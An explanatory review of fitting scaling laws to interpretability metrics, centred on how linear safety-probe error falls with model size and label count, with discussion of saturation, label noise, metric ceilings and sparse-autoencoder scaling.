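# Fitting scaling laws to interpretability metrics: saturation, non-monotonic trends and few model sizes

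## Scaling laws and the metrics they are fitted to

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that relates a measured quantity to a machine-learning model's size, the amount of data it trained on, or the computation used to train it. Scaling laws became well known through research on the prediction error of large language models, which learn to predict the next fragment of a text. More recent work fits the same formulas to interpretability metrics, which describe a model's internal workings instead of its output. One such metric is the accuracy with which a small classifier labels sentences as true or false using the numbers inside a model. Researchers hope to measure a few small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the value for a large one.

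*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far. Wu and Wei tested classifiers of this sort on 20 models from five families, where a family is a set of models released together under one name in several sizes. They tested two to seven sizes per family.

### Power laws and irreducible error

A scaling law is usually a power law, y = A N^(−α), where y is the metric and N is the model's number of parameters, the values set by training. A is the value of y at N = 1. The exponent α determines how steeply y changes with N, since every doubling of N multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(−α). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − α log N, a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore draw scaling data on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, and check whether the points fall on a line.

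Some quantities cannot fall to zero however large the model grows. For example, a probe tested against partly wrong labels will keep making apparent mistakes. The formula then needs a constant c, the irreducible error: y = A N^(−α) + c. On log-log axes, the constant bends the otherwise straight line, as an invented example with α = 0.5 and c = 0.04 shows.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without a constant | With irreducible error 0.04 |
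|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.065 |

Values in the middle column halve with every fourfold increase in model size. In the right-hand column, the slope on a log-log plot falls from 0.39 between the two smallest models to 0.23 between the two largest. This bend is easy to miss because a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the column's four values accounts for 99% of their variance. The fitted exponent is 0.31 instead of 0.5, and at 256 billion parameters the line gives 0.040, but the true value is 0.0525.

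### The precedent of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the cross-entropy: the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this loss on models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found a power law in size with an exponent of 0.076, so that each doubling leaves about 95% of the loss. They used no constant, although they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

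L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens and N counts single parameters, not billions. They interpreted the 1.69 as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. From their fits they concluded that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and they tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters that beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a wide range of tasks for the same training computation.

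A scaling exponent means little without the formula it belongs to. Most of the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34 comes from the constant 1.69 in Hoffmann's formula, because Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss and Hoffmann's describes only the part above that constant. Assuming unlimited data, the slope of the whole loss in Hoffmann's formula is about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, on either side of Kaplan's figure.

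Even with hundreds of models, the constants were sensitive to the fitting procedure. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published figure and refitted the formula, getting an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. They calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original fitting software had stopped too early. Theory has also lagged behind the measurements. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, present what they describe as the first theory to predict such exponents for modern language models from the statistics of real text, but it covers only the case where data is the limiting factor.

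### Probes, steering vectors and geometric statistics

Interpretability metrics start from activations, the intermediate numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and its layers update that vector one after another. Most methods take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Larger models have longer vectors. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 24 layers and 896 numbers per token at each layer, and the largest has 80 layers and 8,192.

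A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. They run labelled texts through the model, record the vector h at a chosen layer and token, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for one label and low for the other. This does not change the model. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests there are 10,000 such pairs, and a probe that scores the harmful request higher in 9,000 of them has an AUROC of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5. Wu and Wei treat probe error, 1 − AUROC, as the counterpart of loss. In this example it is 0.1.

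Steering changes a model's activations instead of only recording them. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes a widely used method called contrastive activation addition. For each of a set of multiple-choice questions, researchers pair the answer that shows some behaviour with the answer that does not. They record the activations for both answers at one layer and average the differences across the questions to get a steering vector v. Adding λv to the activations while the model runs should push it towards the behaviour, with the multiplier λ setting the strength. The metric is steering efficacy, the change in some measure of behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other.

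*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other recipes for steering vectors. One uses a single pair of prompts. Another trains a probe on each attention head, a subunit of a layer, and keeps the most predictive heads. Steering strength is hard to compare between models because the typical size of the activations changes with depth and architecture. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the size of the added vector relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer.

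A geometric statistic describes the shape of the cloud of points formed by a model's activations on many texts. Calculating it requires no labels or interventions. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the cloud spreads in, intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it, and anisotropy measures how unevenly the activations spread over the available directions. Unlike with an error, a larger value is not in itself better or worse.

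### Why the success with loss does not carry over

Kaplan and colleagues plotted the same cross-entropy loss that they trained their models to minimise, but pretraining does not reward a model for separating truth from falsehood along one direction at a middle layer. This separation may arise as a by-product, and it may be stronger in larger models, but each metric needs its own evidence. Scaling studies provide little of it because they have used cross-entropy almost exclusively, as Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remark in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*.

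Benchmark scores are the closest comparison with a long record because, like interpretability metrics, they are measured after training. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. The others got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed noise or no trend. The trend also depended on the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

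Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that the negative logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute on twelve popular benchmarks. A fit to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute to within about two percentage points on average. But they trained all the models themselves with one architecture, and for this law they held the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20. They also corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing and, before extrapolating, excluded runs within five points of chance. Their law has no irreducible error term because they assumed that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, though they concede that mislabelled questions can break that assumption.

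So a metric that training does not target can still follow a power law, at least with that much control. Wu and Wei had less control because they probed models that other organisations had already trained. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the literature that a clever choice of metric removes some, but not all, of the irregularity in benchmark trends.

Many interpretability metrics are bounded, as AUROC is by 1, so a curve can flatten because the metric is near its limit. The metrics also depend on choices that measuring loss doesn't involve, such as which part of the model to probe. Wu and Wei found that the best single layer for a probe separating true statements from false ones was 64 to 80% of the way through each Qwen2.5 model. Using that layer instead of the last one lowered the probe error by 0.084 in the smallest model and by 0.018 in the largest. *LLMs Encode How Difficult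 Problems Are* (2025) notes that some researchers instead probe individual attention heads, and others the combined output of all heads in a layer.

The exponent depends on which tokens and layers a probe uses. Wu and Wei compared a probe that uses one token at one layer with a probe that uses every token at every layer. The all-layer probe had the smaller exponent in 22 of the 30 combinations of task and model family. Its exponents ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, so doubling model size removed between 3% and 35% of the error.

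### Parameters or compute on the horizontal axis

Some studies plot a metric against parameters and others against training compute, and the exponents from the two kinds of fit are not interchangeable. Compute C, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which is used to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with a more exact count on six models and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

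Suppose that y = A N^(−α) describes a set of models. If they all trained on the same number of tokens, C is proportional to N, so y ∝ C^(−α) and the exponent is unchanged. Several large models from 2020 to 2022 shared a token budget, including GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion), which both trained on 300 billion tokens. If the token count is instead proportional to size, D = kN, then C = 6kN². N then grows as the square root of C, so y ∝ C^(−α/2) and the exponent is halved. The Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, follow this pattern with 20 tokens per parameter.

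Wu and Wei's exponent for the truth task on Qwen2.5 is 0.22 in parameters. If every model were trained on the same number of tokens, the exponent in compute would also be 0.22, and doubling the compute would multiply the error by 0.86. If tokens grew in proportion to parameters, the exponent in compute would be 0.11 and the factor would be 0.93. More generally, if tokens grow as N^p, where N is the number of parameters, an exponent of α in parameters becomes α/(1 + p) in compute. A model family with uneven token counts has no single conversion.

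Scaling tokens in proportion to model size also makes the exponent in N harder to interpret, because the larger models have had more data as well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show this for Hoffmann's formula in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. Substituting D = kN gives A N^(−α) + B k^(−β) N^(−β) plus the constant, where β is the exponent for data. When α and β are equal, the two terms merge into a single power law, (A + B k^(−α)) N^(−α), and measurements at that ratio cannot separate the effect of size from that of data, however many there are. The published values of α and β for loss are close, at 0.34 and 0.28 in the original fit and 0.35 and 0.37 in the refit.

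The choice of which parameters to count can affect the fitted exponent. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. They also disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with compute, with Kaplan's exponent at 0.73 and Hoffmann's at 0.50. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of this disagreement to the difference in counting. When they simulated Hoffmann's law over Kaplan's small models without the embeddings, they obtained an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Embeddings make up a smaller share of large models, so the effect mainly distorts the low end of a series.

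Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, raise a similar problem. Wu and Wei measured a probe error of 0.044 on a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The line fitted to ordinary models in that family gives an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion.

### Forecasts and claims about scale

A team that must monitor a new model wants to predict, before anyone collects labels, how well a probe will work on it. Why the error falls hardly matters for this prediction, as long as the next model continues the trend. The team can test the method by leaving out its largest model and predicting the probe's error on that model from the others. A close fit to all the data can't replace this test. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula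 fits the full set of Hoffmann's runs well, but that its predictions from smaller runs get worse as the compute gap to the held-out runs widens.

Other researchers want to identify the effect of scale, for instance to claim that larger models represent truth in a form that is easier to extract. The curve supports that claim only if it reflects size itself, and not extra data or a better training method that came with size. A curve can forecast well without meeting this condition. In the case that Kricheli and colleagues analyse, a curve fitted to models with 20 tokens per parameter can describe further models at that ratio well, but it cannot determine how much of the improvement a larger model would keep if the token count did not increase with size.

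## Probe error as a power law in model size

Wu and Wei wanted to predict a probe's error from the size of the model and the number of labels the probe trains on. They needed enough labels for the error to level off, but most public safety datasets were too easy or had too few labels. They therefore built six datasets, each with up to a million training labels and a separate test set of 36,000 examples. Three of the tasks are to recognise false statements, an assistant's agreement with a user's false claim, and breaches of a content policy. The other three concern harmful requests that appear on their own, inside text designed to make a model comply, or hidden in data that an AI agent reads.

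Each dataset consists of minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. The truth task fills 37 sentence templates, one for each kind of fact, such as birthplace, with facts from a public database. The false example in each pair gives an answer that is true of someone or something else. No kind of fact appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe can't score well just by learning which birthplaces are common.

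All 20 models are base models, meaning they have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Seven are Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The others are four sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. For every model and task, Wu and Wei trained probes on ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, each roughly three times the last. They ran each setup with three random seeds and averaged the results.

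Their single-layer probe, the last-token probe, is a logistic regression on the final token of the prompt. Their all-layer probe scores every token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest smoothed score. They call it CC++, after the monitoring system it comes from. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

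### The size law

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on the truth task is 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 on the largest. The largest model has 147 times the parameters and 3.2 times less error, and log 3.2 / log 147 gives an exponent of about 0.23. Wu and Wei used all seven sizes and fitted a straight line to the logarithms by least squares. Their result is

E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22),

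where N is in billions and E(N) is the limiting error, the error that remains when labels are plentiful. The exponent has a standard error of 0.02. The line accounts for 94% of the variance in log error, and no model lies more than 0.012 from it.

This formula has no constant term for irreducible error. To check whether it needed one, the paper also fits two formulas that include it. The fitted constant was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth. This does not prove that the error would keep falling towards zero in models beyond 72 billion parameters. The paper notes that earlier work on image models fitted probe error with a power law plus a constant.

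Extra layers cannot account for the fall in error with model size, although larger models usually have more layers and the all-layer probe grows with them. Three pairs of models in the study have the same number of layers but different sizes. Across the six tasks, the all-layer probe's error on the larger model averaged 70% of its error on the smaller one, the same figure that the fitted size laws give. The last-token probe, which uses one layer, also had a lower error on the larger model in all 18 comparisons.

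### The label law

With very few labels, a probe is close to guessing, so its error starts near 0.5 and falls towards E(N) as labels accumulate. The error with D labels is therefore E(N) plus a fraction of the distance 0.5 − E(N), and that fraction shrinks as D grows. Wu and Wei tried six standard learning-curve functions for this fraction. Among those with one constant per model, the Hill function, D₀/(D₀ + D), fitted best. With D₀ labels, the error has fallen half of the way from 0.5 to E(N), and with 9D₀ labels it has fallen nine tenths of the way.

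They first fitted a separate half-way point for each Qwen2.5 model on the truth task. The third column below shows the fitted points, beside the values calculated from their final formulas.

| Model size (billions) | Limiting error from the size law | Half-way point fitted to that model (labels) | Half-way point from 3,427/√N (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 8,177 | 4,900 |
| 1.5 | 0.134 | 2,036 | 2,760 |
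| 3 | 0.115 | 975 | 1,950 |
| 7 | 0.095 | 2,132 | 1,240 |
| 14 | 0.082 | 846 | 890 |
| 32 | 0.069 | 1,356 | 600 |
| 72 | 0.058 | 243 | 400 |

On log-log axes the fitted half-way points fall with a slope of −0.51. Wu and Wei rounded this to −1/2 and wrote D₀ = B/√N, with one constant B for the whole family. Substituting this into D₀/(D₀ + D) and multiplying top and bottom by √N gives the label law:

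E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,427.

The square root is thus a rounded measurement with no theory behind it. The slope's standard error is 0.15, so the range within two standard errors is about 0.2 to 0.8. The fall in the half-way point is itself more surprising, because the all-layer probe has 30 times as many weights on the largest model as on the smallest, and probes with more weights usually need more labels. Parameter count may not be the variable that matters here, since a version of the formula that uses the length of the activation vectors instead of √N fits almost as well.

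For example, the 14-billion model has 14.77 billion parameters, so its limiting error is 0.147 × 14.77^(−0.216) = 0.082. With 10,000 labels, D√N is 10,000 × √14.77 ≈ 38,400, and the remaining fraction is 3,427/(3,427 + 38,400) = 0.082, which matches the limiting error only by coincidence. The predicted error is 0.082 + (0.5 − 0.082) × 0.082 = 0.116.

The measured curve for this model reaches an error of 0.15 at about 3,700 labels and 0.10 at about 17,000, while the formula gives 4,600 and 20,000. The formula is much less accurate for the 32-billion-parameter model, where it gives 1,400 labels for an error of 0.20 but the probe needed 4,700. Over all 70 measurements, the root-mean-square deviation is 0.030 and the largest deviation is 0.115. With a separate half-way point for each model, the root-mean-square deviation falls to 0.017.

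The last-token probe's error falls more gradually as labels are added, so Wu and Wei added a steepness constant g to its formula. The remaining fraction becomes B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g). With g = 1 this is the label law above, and reducing the remaining fraction from a half to a tenth takes nine times as many labels. On Qwen2.5 they found g = 0.61, so the same reduction takes about 37 times as many. The extra constant reduced the typical deviation from 0.033 to 0.025.

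They left g out of the all-layer probe's formula because it barely improved most of the fits. The exceptions were harmful requests on their own, where the fitted g was 0.42, and harmful requests hidden in an agent's data, where it was 0.37. Including g cut the typical deviation from 0.040 to 0.012 for the first and from 0.045 to 0.015 for the second. Steepness therefore depends on the task as well as the probe.

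### How far the constants vary

Wu and Wei claim that the formulas carry over to other families, tasks and probes, and that only the constants change. The constants vary greatly, as the table shows for the truth task with the all-layer probe. The last column gives the best-fitting exponent on N when the label law does not fix it at 1/2.

| Family | Sizes tested | Exponent α of the size law | B in the label law | Free exponent on N in the label law |
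|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.405 | 404 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.335 | 1,252 | 0.16 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.104 | 1,449 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.174 | 2,848 | 0.27 |

Across all 30 combinations of task and family, the last-token probe's α varies even more than the all-layer probe's, from 0.05 to 1.1 compared with 0.04 to 0.63. At α = 1.1, doubling the model's size removes more than half of the error. The error fell with size in all 30 combinations for both probes, which is the most consistent result in the study. The close fits are weaker evidence for a power law than they seem, because most of them use few points. The six OLMo-3 combinations have two points each, which a line always fits exactly, and six others have three. Only the six Qwen2.5 combinations have more than four.

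Within Qwen2.5, the size law fits the content-policy task worst, with an average deviation of 0.016. Wu and Wei suspect that the labels are noisy, because they came from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models. The label law's typical deviation ranges from 0.025 to 0.045 across the six tasks, and its largest deviation is 0.122. B ranges from 111 to 3,427, so the number of labels that a model of a given size needs to get half-way varies about thirtyfold.

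The square root is the least secure part of the label law. Fitting the exponent freely gave values from 0.11 to 0.64 for the all-layer probe and from 0.50 to 1.48 for the last-token probe. In 12 of the 15 settings, the 90% interval for the exponent excludes 1/2, although these intervals reflect only the variation between seeds. The exponent matters in practice because a model ten times larger reaches its half-way point with 68% fewer labels if the exponent is 1/2, 22% fewer if it is 0.11 and 97% fewer if it is 1.48.

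Wu and Wei kept 1/2 because fitting the exponent freely hardly improved predictions of held-out results. When all five families share one exponent on the truth task, its fitted value is 0.47 for the all-layer probe, so 1/2 is a reasonable average for that probe. The shared exponent is 0.85 for the last-token probe, but they used 1/2 there too so that both probes would have the same label term.

### Other formulas for the same data

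Wu and Wei compared their formulas with two standard ones from research on pretraining loss. The first is Hoffmann and colleagues' additive formula, refitted to probe error with D as the number of labels. The second is Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula, which combines model size and data inside one power and to which Wu and Wei added a constant. Each has five constants, while Wu and Wei's own pair of laws has three.

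They compared their laws with the additive and joint forms on a practical decision. Someone with probes on small models wants to reach a lower target error, and can either collect more labels for the current model or move to the next larger one. They measured each option by the number of parameters times the number of labels, and kept 45 cases in which both options could reach the target and one product was at least twice the other. Their laws identified the option with the smaller product in 33 cases, the additive form in 17 and the joint form in 20, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from random guessing.

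The additive form did poorly because its data term is the same for every model size, while the fitted half-way points in Qwen2.5 fall from about 8,200 labels to 240. Also, neither standard form levels off at 0.5 when labels are few. A rule that fits no formula did better than both. It switches to the larger model once extra labels have stopped helping much, and it was right in 26 cases.

The result is good evidence that formulas for pretraining loss don't suit probes. It is weaker evidence for Wu and Wei's replacement, because the test cases come from the same datasets and models they used to develop it. Their cost measure also omits the expense of obtaining labels, which may be the larger cost.

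### What a shared formula can establish

When every constant has to be refitted, only the shape of the curve carries over from one family to another. A team that can probe a few small models in a new family can use that shape to extrapolate to larger ones. The shape is of little use to a team with a single model, because the formula doesn't determine the new family's exponent. A tenfold increase in size would leave 79% of the error at Ministral-3's exponent and 39% at Qwen3.5's.

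Many falling curves look like a power law over a narrow range. The largest Ministral-3 model has 3.6 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the largest OLMo-3 model has 4.4 times as many. Only Qwen2.5, with a ratio of 147, allows a test of the curve's shape over a wide range. Still, the power law in size predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line.

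The fits do not show that parameter count is the cause. In one analysis, Wu and Wei pooled the model families, fitted one common slope, and used it to predict the probe error of a model left out of the fit. Across the six tasks, parameter count and vector length predicted about equally well, and predictions were typically off by about 24%. Vector length did better on the truth task.

The error on the truth task is also ambiguous. A probe can fail because the model never learned the fact, or because the model learned it but its activations don't reveal it. Larger models have learned more facts, so the error could fall with size even if truth became no easier to extract. For the task on agreement with false claims, Wu and Wei kept only facts that a small Qwen2.5 model classified correctly, and the exponent there is 0.41 instead of 0.22. This suggests that learning more facts doesn't fully explain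 the fall in error. But passing the filter was weak evidence that the model had learned a fact, because only about an eighth of the pairs passed, and random yes-or-no answers would pass a quarter.

### Other studies of probes across model sizes

Researchers observed that probes work better on larger models before they tried to fit a law to the trend. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines from their names. They measured success by R², the share of variation the probe explains.

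Across Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, probe R² rose from 0.881 to 0.896 to 0.911 for places around the world, and from 0.219 to 0.237 to 0.359 for places in New York City. It rose at each step on all six of the study's datasets. The study fitted no scaling law, but if 1 − R² is treated as the error, comparing the smallest and largest models gives exponents between about 0.09 and 0.27. These are similar in size to many of Wu and Wei's, although the two kinds of error are not directly comparable.

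*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, published a year before Wu and Wei, probed 60 models for the difficulty of maths and coding problems and fitted a power law to the gap between the probe's rank correlation and 1. The exponents were 0.066 for coding problems, 0.045 for competition maths with human difficulty ratings and 0.020 for school maths with ratings derived from language models. Model size accounted for 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the gap on competition maths and 12% on school maths. The paper calls the relationship on competition maths strong, although size leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. It fitted a single line across several families and many specialised variants, whereas Wu and Wei fitted a separate line to each family.

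Two studies of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, reached opposite conclusions. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed a power law across 15 models. They gave no exponent and drew a smoothed trend line through models from four families, with one to five sizes per family. They excluded the Qwen models from the main analysis because they suspected contaminated training data. Awareness in those models did not rise with size, according to their appendix.

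*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen2.5 and found no power law. The best AUROC in that family peaked at 3 billion parameters, and in Gemma 2 it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark. The test set has only 200 examples of each kind, but that alone does not explain the fall in Gemma 2, because an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024 with that many examples.

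Manek's result does not directly contradict Wu and Wei's, even though both studied Qwen2.5. Manek computed a direction as the difference between average activations on 203 pairs of synthetic prompts and tested it on a separate benchmark, so the score depends on how well the direction transfers as well as on how readable the property is. Wu and Wei's size law describes probes trained on a million labels from the same kind of data as the test set. With a few hundred labels, their probes are still far from the limiting error on several tasks.

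Some trends look more like a step than a power law. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes probes for a pairing stated in the prompt. On Pythia models, probe accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, then higher and similar at every size from 1 billion up. A power law fitted across that step would predict further gains that the larger models do not show.

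*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether probes could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 67 datasets. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest of 25 models, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Model size was the best predictor of the success rate. But each dataset counts as either a success or a failure, so the rate can jump even if every probe improves smoothly.

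Other comparisons cover too few model sizes to test the shape of the trend. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports scores of 0.887 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), probes on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters did consistently better on the larger models. Both trends are in the same direction as Wu and Wei's.

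### Reconstruction loss in sparse autoencoders

The best-known scaling law in interpretability is for sparse autoencoders rather than probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of learned components, called latents, using only a few at a time. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted its reconstruction loss on GPT-4 activations as a power law in the number of latents plus an irreducible error. Both terms depend on how many latents may be active at once. With 32 active latents, their constants give an exponent of 0.16 and an irreducible error of 0.20. When they varied the size of the model under study instead, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same loss, and the exponent was worse. A larger model can therefore be harder to reconstruct in full even if it is easier to probe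 for a particular property.

Later work has narrowed what that law implies. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found exponents of 0.12 to 0.18 on text embeddings, with no irreducible term in the formula. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer. Gao and colleagues also began without an irreducible error and added one when a wider range of autoencoder sizes showed the curve flattening, which is a reason for caution about the zero constants in Wu and Wei's fits. A lower loss also need not mean that the autoencoder has found proportionally more features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses features that vary continuously instead of lying along one direction. In one regime of its theory, a growing autoencoder uses most of its new latents to describe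 common features more finely, so the loss keeps falling while the discovery of rare features lags.

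## Ceilings, baselines and the choice of scale

Wu and Wei fitted their size law to an error, but most studies report the AUROC itself or an accuracy, neither of which can exceed 1. When the error falls as a power law, these scores appear to level off. The table shows this for the truth task, using the rounded law AUROC = 1 − 0.15 N^(−0.22).

| Model size (billions) | AUROC | Probe error | −ln(error) | Logit of AUROC |
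|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 0.902 | 0.098 | 2.33 | 2.22 |
| 72 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 2.84 | 2.78 |

Between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, AUROC rises by 0.067 per tenfold increase in size, but between 7 and 72 billion it rises by only 0.039. The negative logarithm of the error rises by 0.51 per tenfold increase in both ranges, so it forms a straight line against log N. Every doubling in size still removes 14% of the remaining error, though someone who saw only the AUROC column could conclude that larger models had almost stopped helping.

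The last column uses the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p, which is another common way to stretch the scale near 1. With E for the error 1 − p, the logit equals −ln E + ln(1 − E). The second term is −0.19 for the smallest model in the table and −0.06 for the largest, and it vanishes as E approaches zero, so the logit and log-error scales nearly agree close to a perfect score. They differ at low scores, because the logit falls without limit as accuracy approaches 0, while the log error flattens out. The logit therefore suits accuracies that range from near 0 to near 1, and a straight line in the logit against log N is an S-shaped curve in accuracy.

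The best scale depends on the purpose. Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 prevents 50 mistakes per thousand cases, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 prevents 10, but both changes halve the error and so are equal in log error. A team concerned with the number of mistakes needs the raw numbers, while log error is more useful for judging whether a trend is continuing.

The scale also affects how well a forecast appears to do, because a fixed tolerance is generous when errors are small. Wu and Wei tried two criteria for success, requiring a forecast to be within 0.02 of the next model's error or within 25% of it. Their size law succeeded in 72% of cases under both, but the straight line they compared it with succeeded in 54% under the first and 43% under the second.

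Another way to avoid the ceiling is to use a stricter metric. Wu and Wei refitted their laws to the miss rate, the share of positive examples that a probe misses when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of negative ones. Random guessing has a miss rate of 99%. The laws deviated from the all-layer probe's miss rates by 0.022 to 0.058, compared with 0.024 to 0.036 for probe error on the same measurements. The shape of the laws is therefore not specific to AUROC.

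### Saturation and its imitations

A probe has truly saturated when no larger model would reduce its error. The dataset, the probe's training or the test set can each flatten the curve before that point.

An easy dataset leaves little room for improvement even on a small model. Wu and Wei probed 26 public safety datasets, and on 14 of them they could also score a classifier based only on which words a text contains, which reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the all-layer probe reached 0.90 or more on 7 of the 14 with only 32 labels, and at least 0.898 on all 14 with the most labels available. If such a dataset gives a flat curve across model sizes, it is probably because the words in a text already predict its label.

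Minimal pairs are meant to remove these cues, but writing the pairs can introduce new ones. Wu and Wei had a language model write their harmful requests and the harmless twins. The word "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the twin. Editing cut this difference to 7,377, about 1.4% of the pairs.

Too few labels can also hide a trend. With 100 labels, Wu and Wei's label law gives an error of 0.49 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.41 on the largest. A power law through those two values has an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.22. The line is nearly flat because neither probe has learned much. More labels fix this, but none of the 14 public datasets had enough to test beyond 31,623 labels.

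Wrong labels in the test set create a floor of their own. Suppose that a random fraction η of the labels is wrong and that the probe's true error is e. Scoring then counts a mistake when the probe errs on a correct label or answers correctly on a wrong one. The measured error is

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

With 2% wrong labels, a true error of e is measured as 0.02 + 0.96e, so a true error of 1% becomes 2.96%, and two thirds of the apparent mistakes come from the wrong labels. The same formula holds for 1 − AUROC when both classes are equally common and equally likely to be mislabeled. A true error of A N^(−α) then appears as 0.02 + 0.96 A N^(−α), a power law whose irreducible error comes entirely from the labels.

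Wu and Wei's data allow a rough check of this effect. A second language model flagged a label in 5.26% of their harmful-request pairs, mostly because it rated the harmful request as too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept these pairs. If all the flagged requests were really harmless, a probe would rank each of them above a harmless example only half the time, and the error could not fall below about 0.026. The fitted line gives 0.009 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, and no model lies more than 0.012 from the line, so that model's error is at most 0.021. The probe must therefore rank most of the flagged requests correctly. Either these requests are mild but still harmful, or the probe uses some other difference between the two sides of a pair.

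An error near zero is very hard to measure with a small test set. A probe with an accuracy of 0.99 on 200 items has made two mistakes. Its estimated error is 0.010, with a standard error of 0.007, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.036, a range of nearly thirtyfold. Under the size law, the error falls by a factor of only 1.7 between 7 and 72 billion parameters. A probe with a true error of 1% also has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 items, in which case neither the log error nor the logit is finite.

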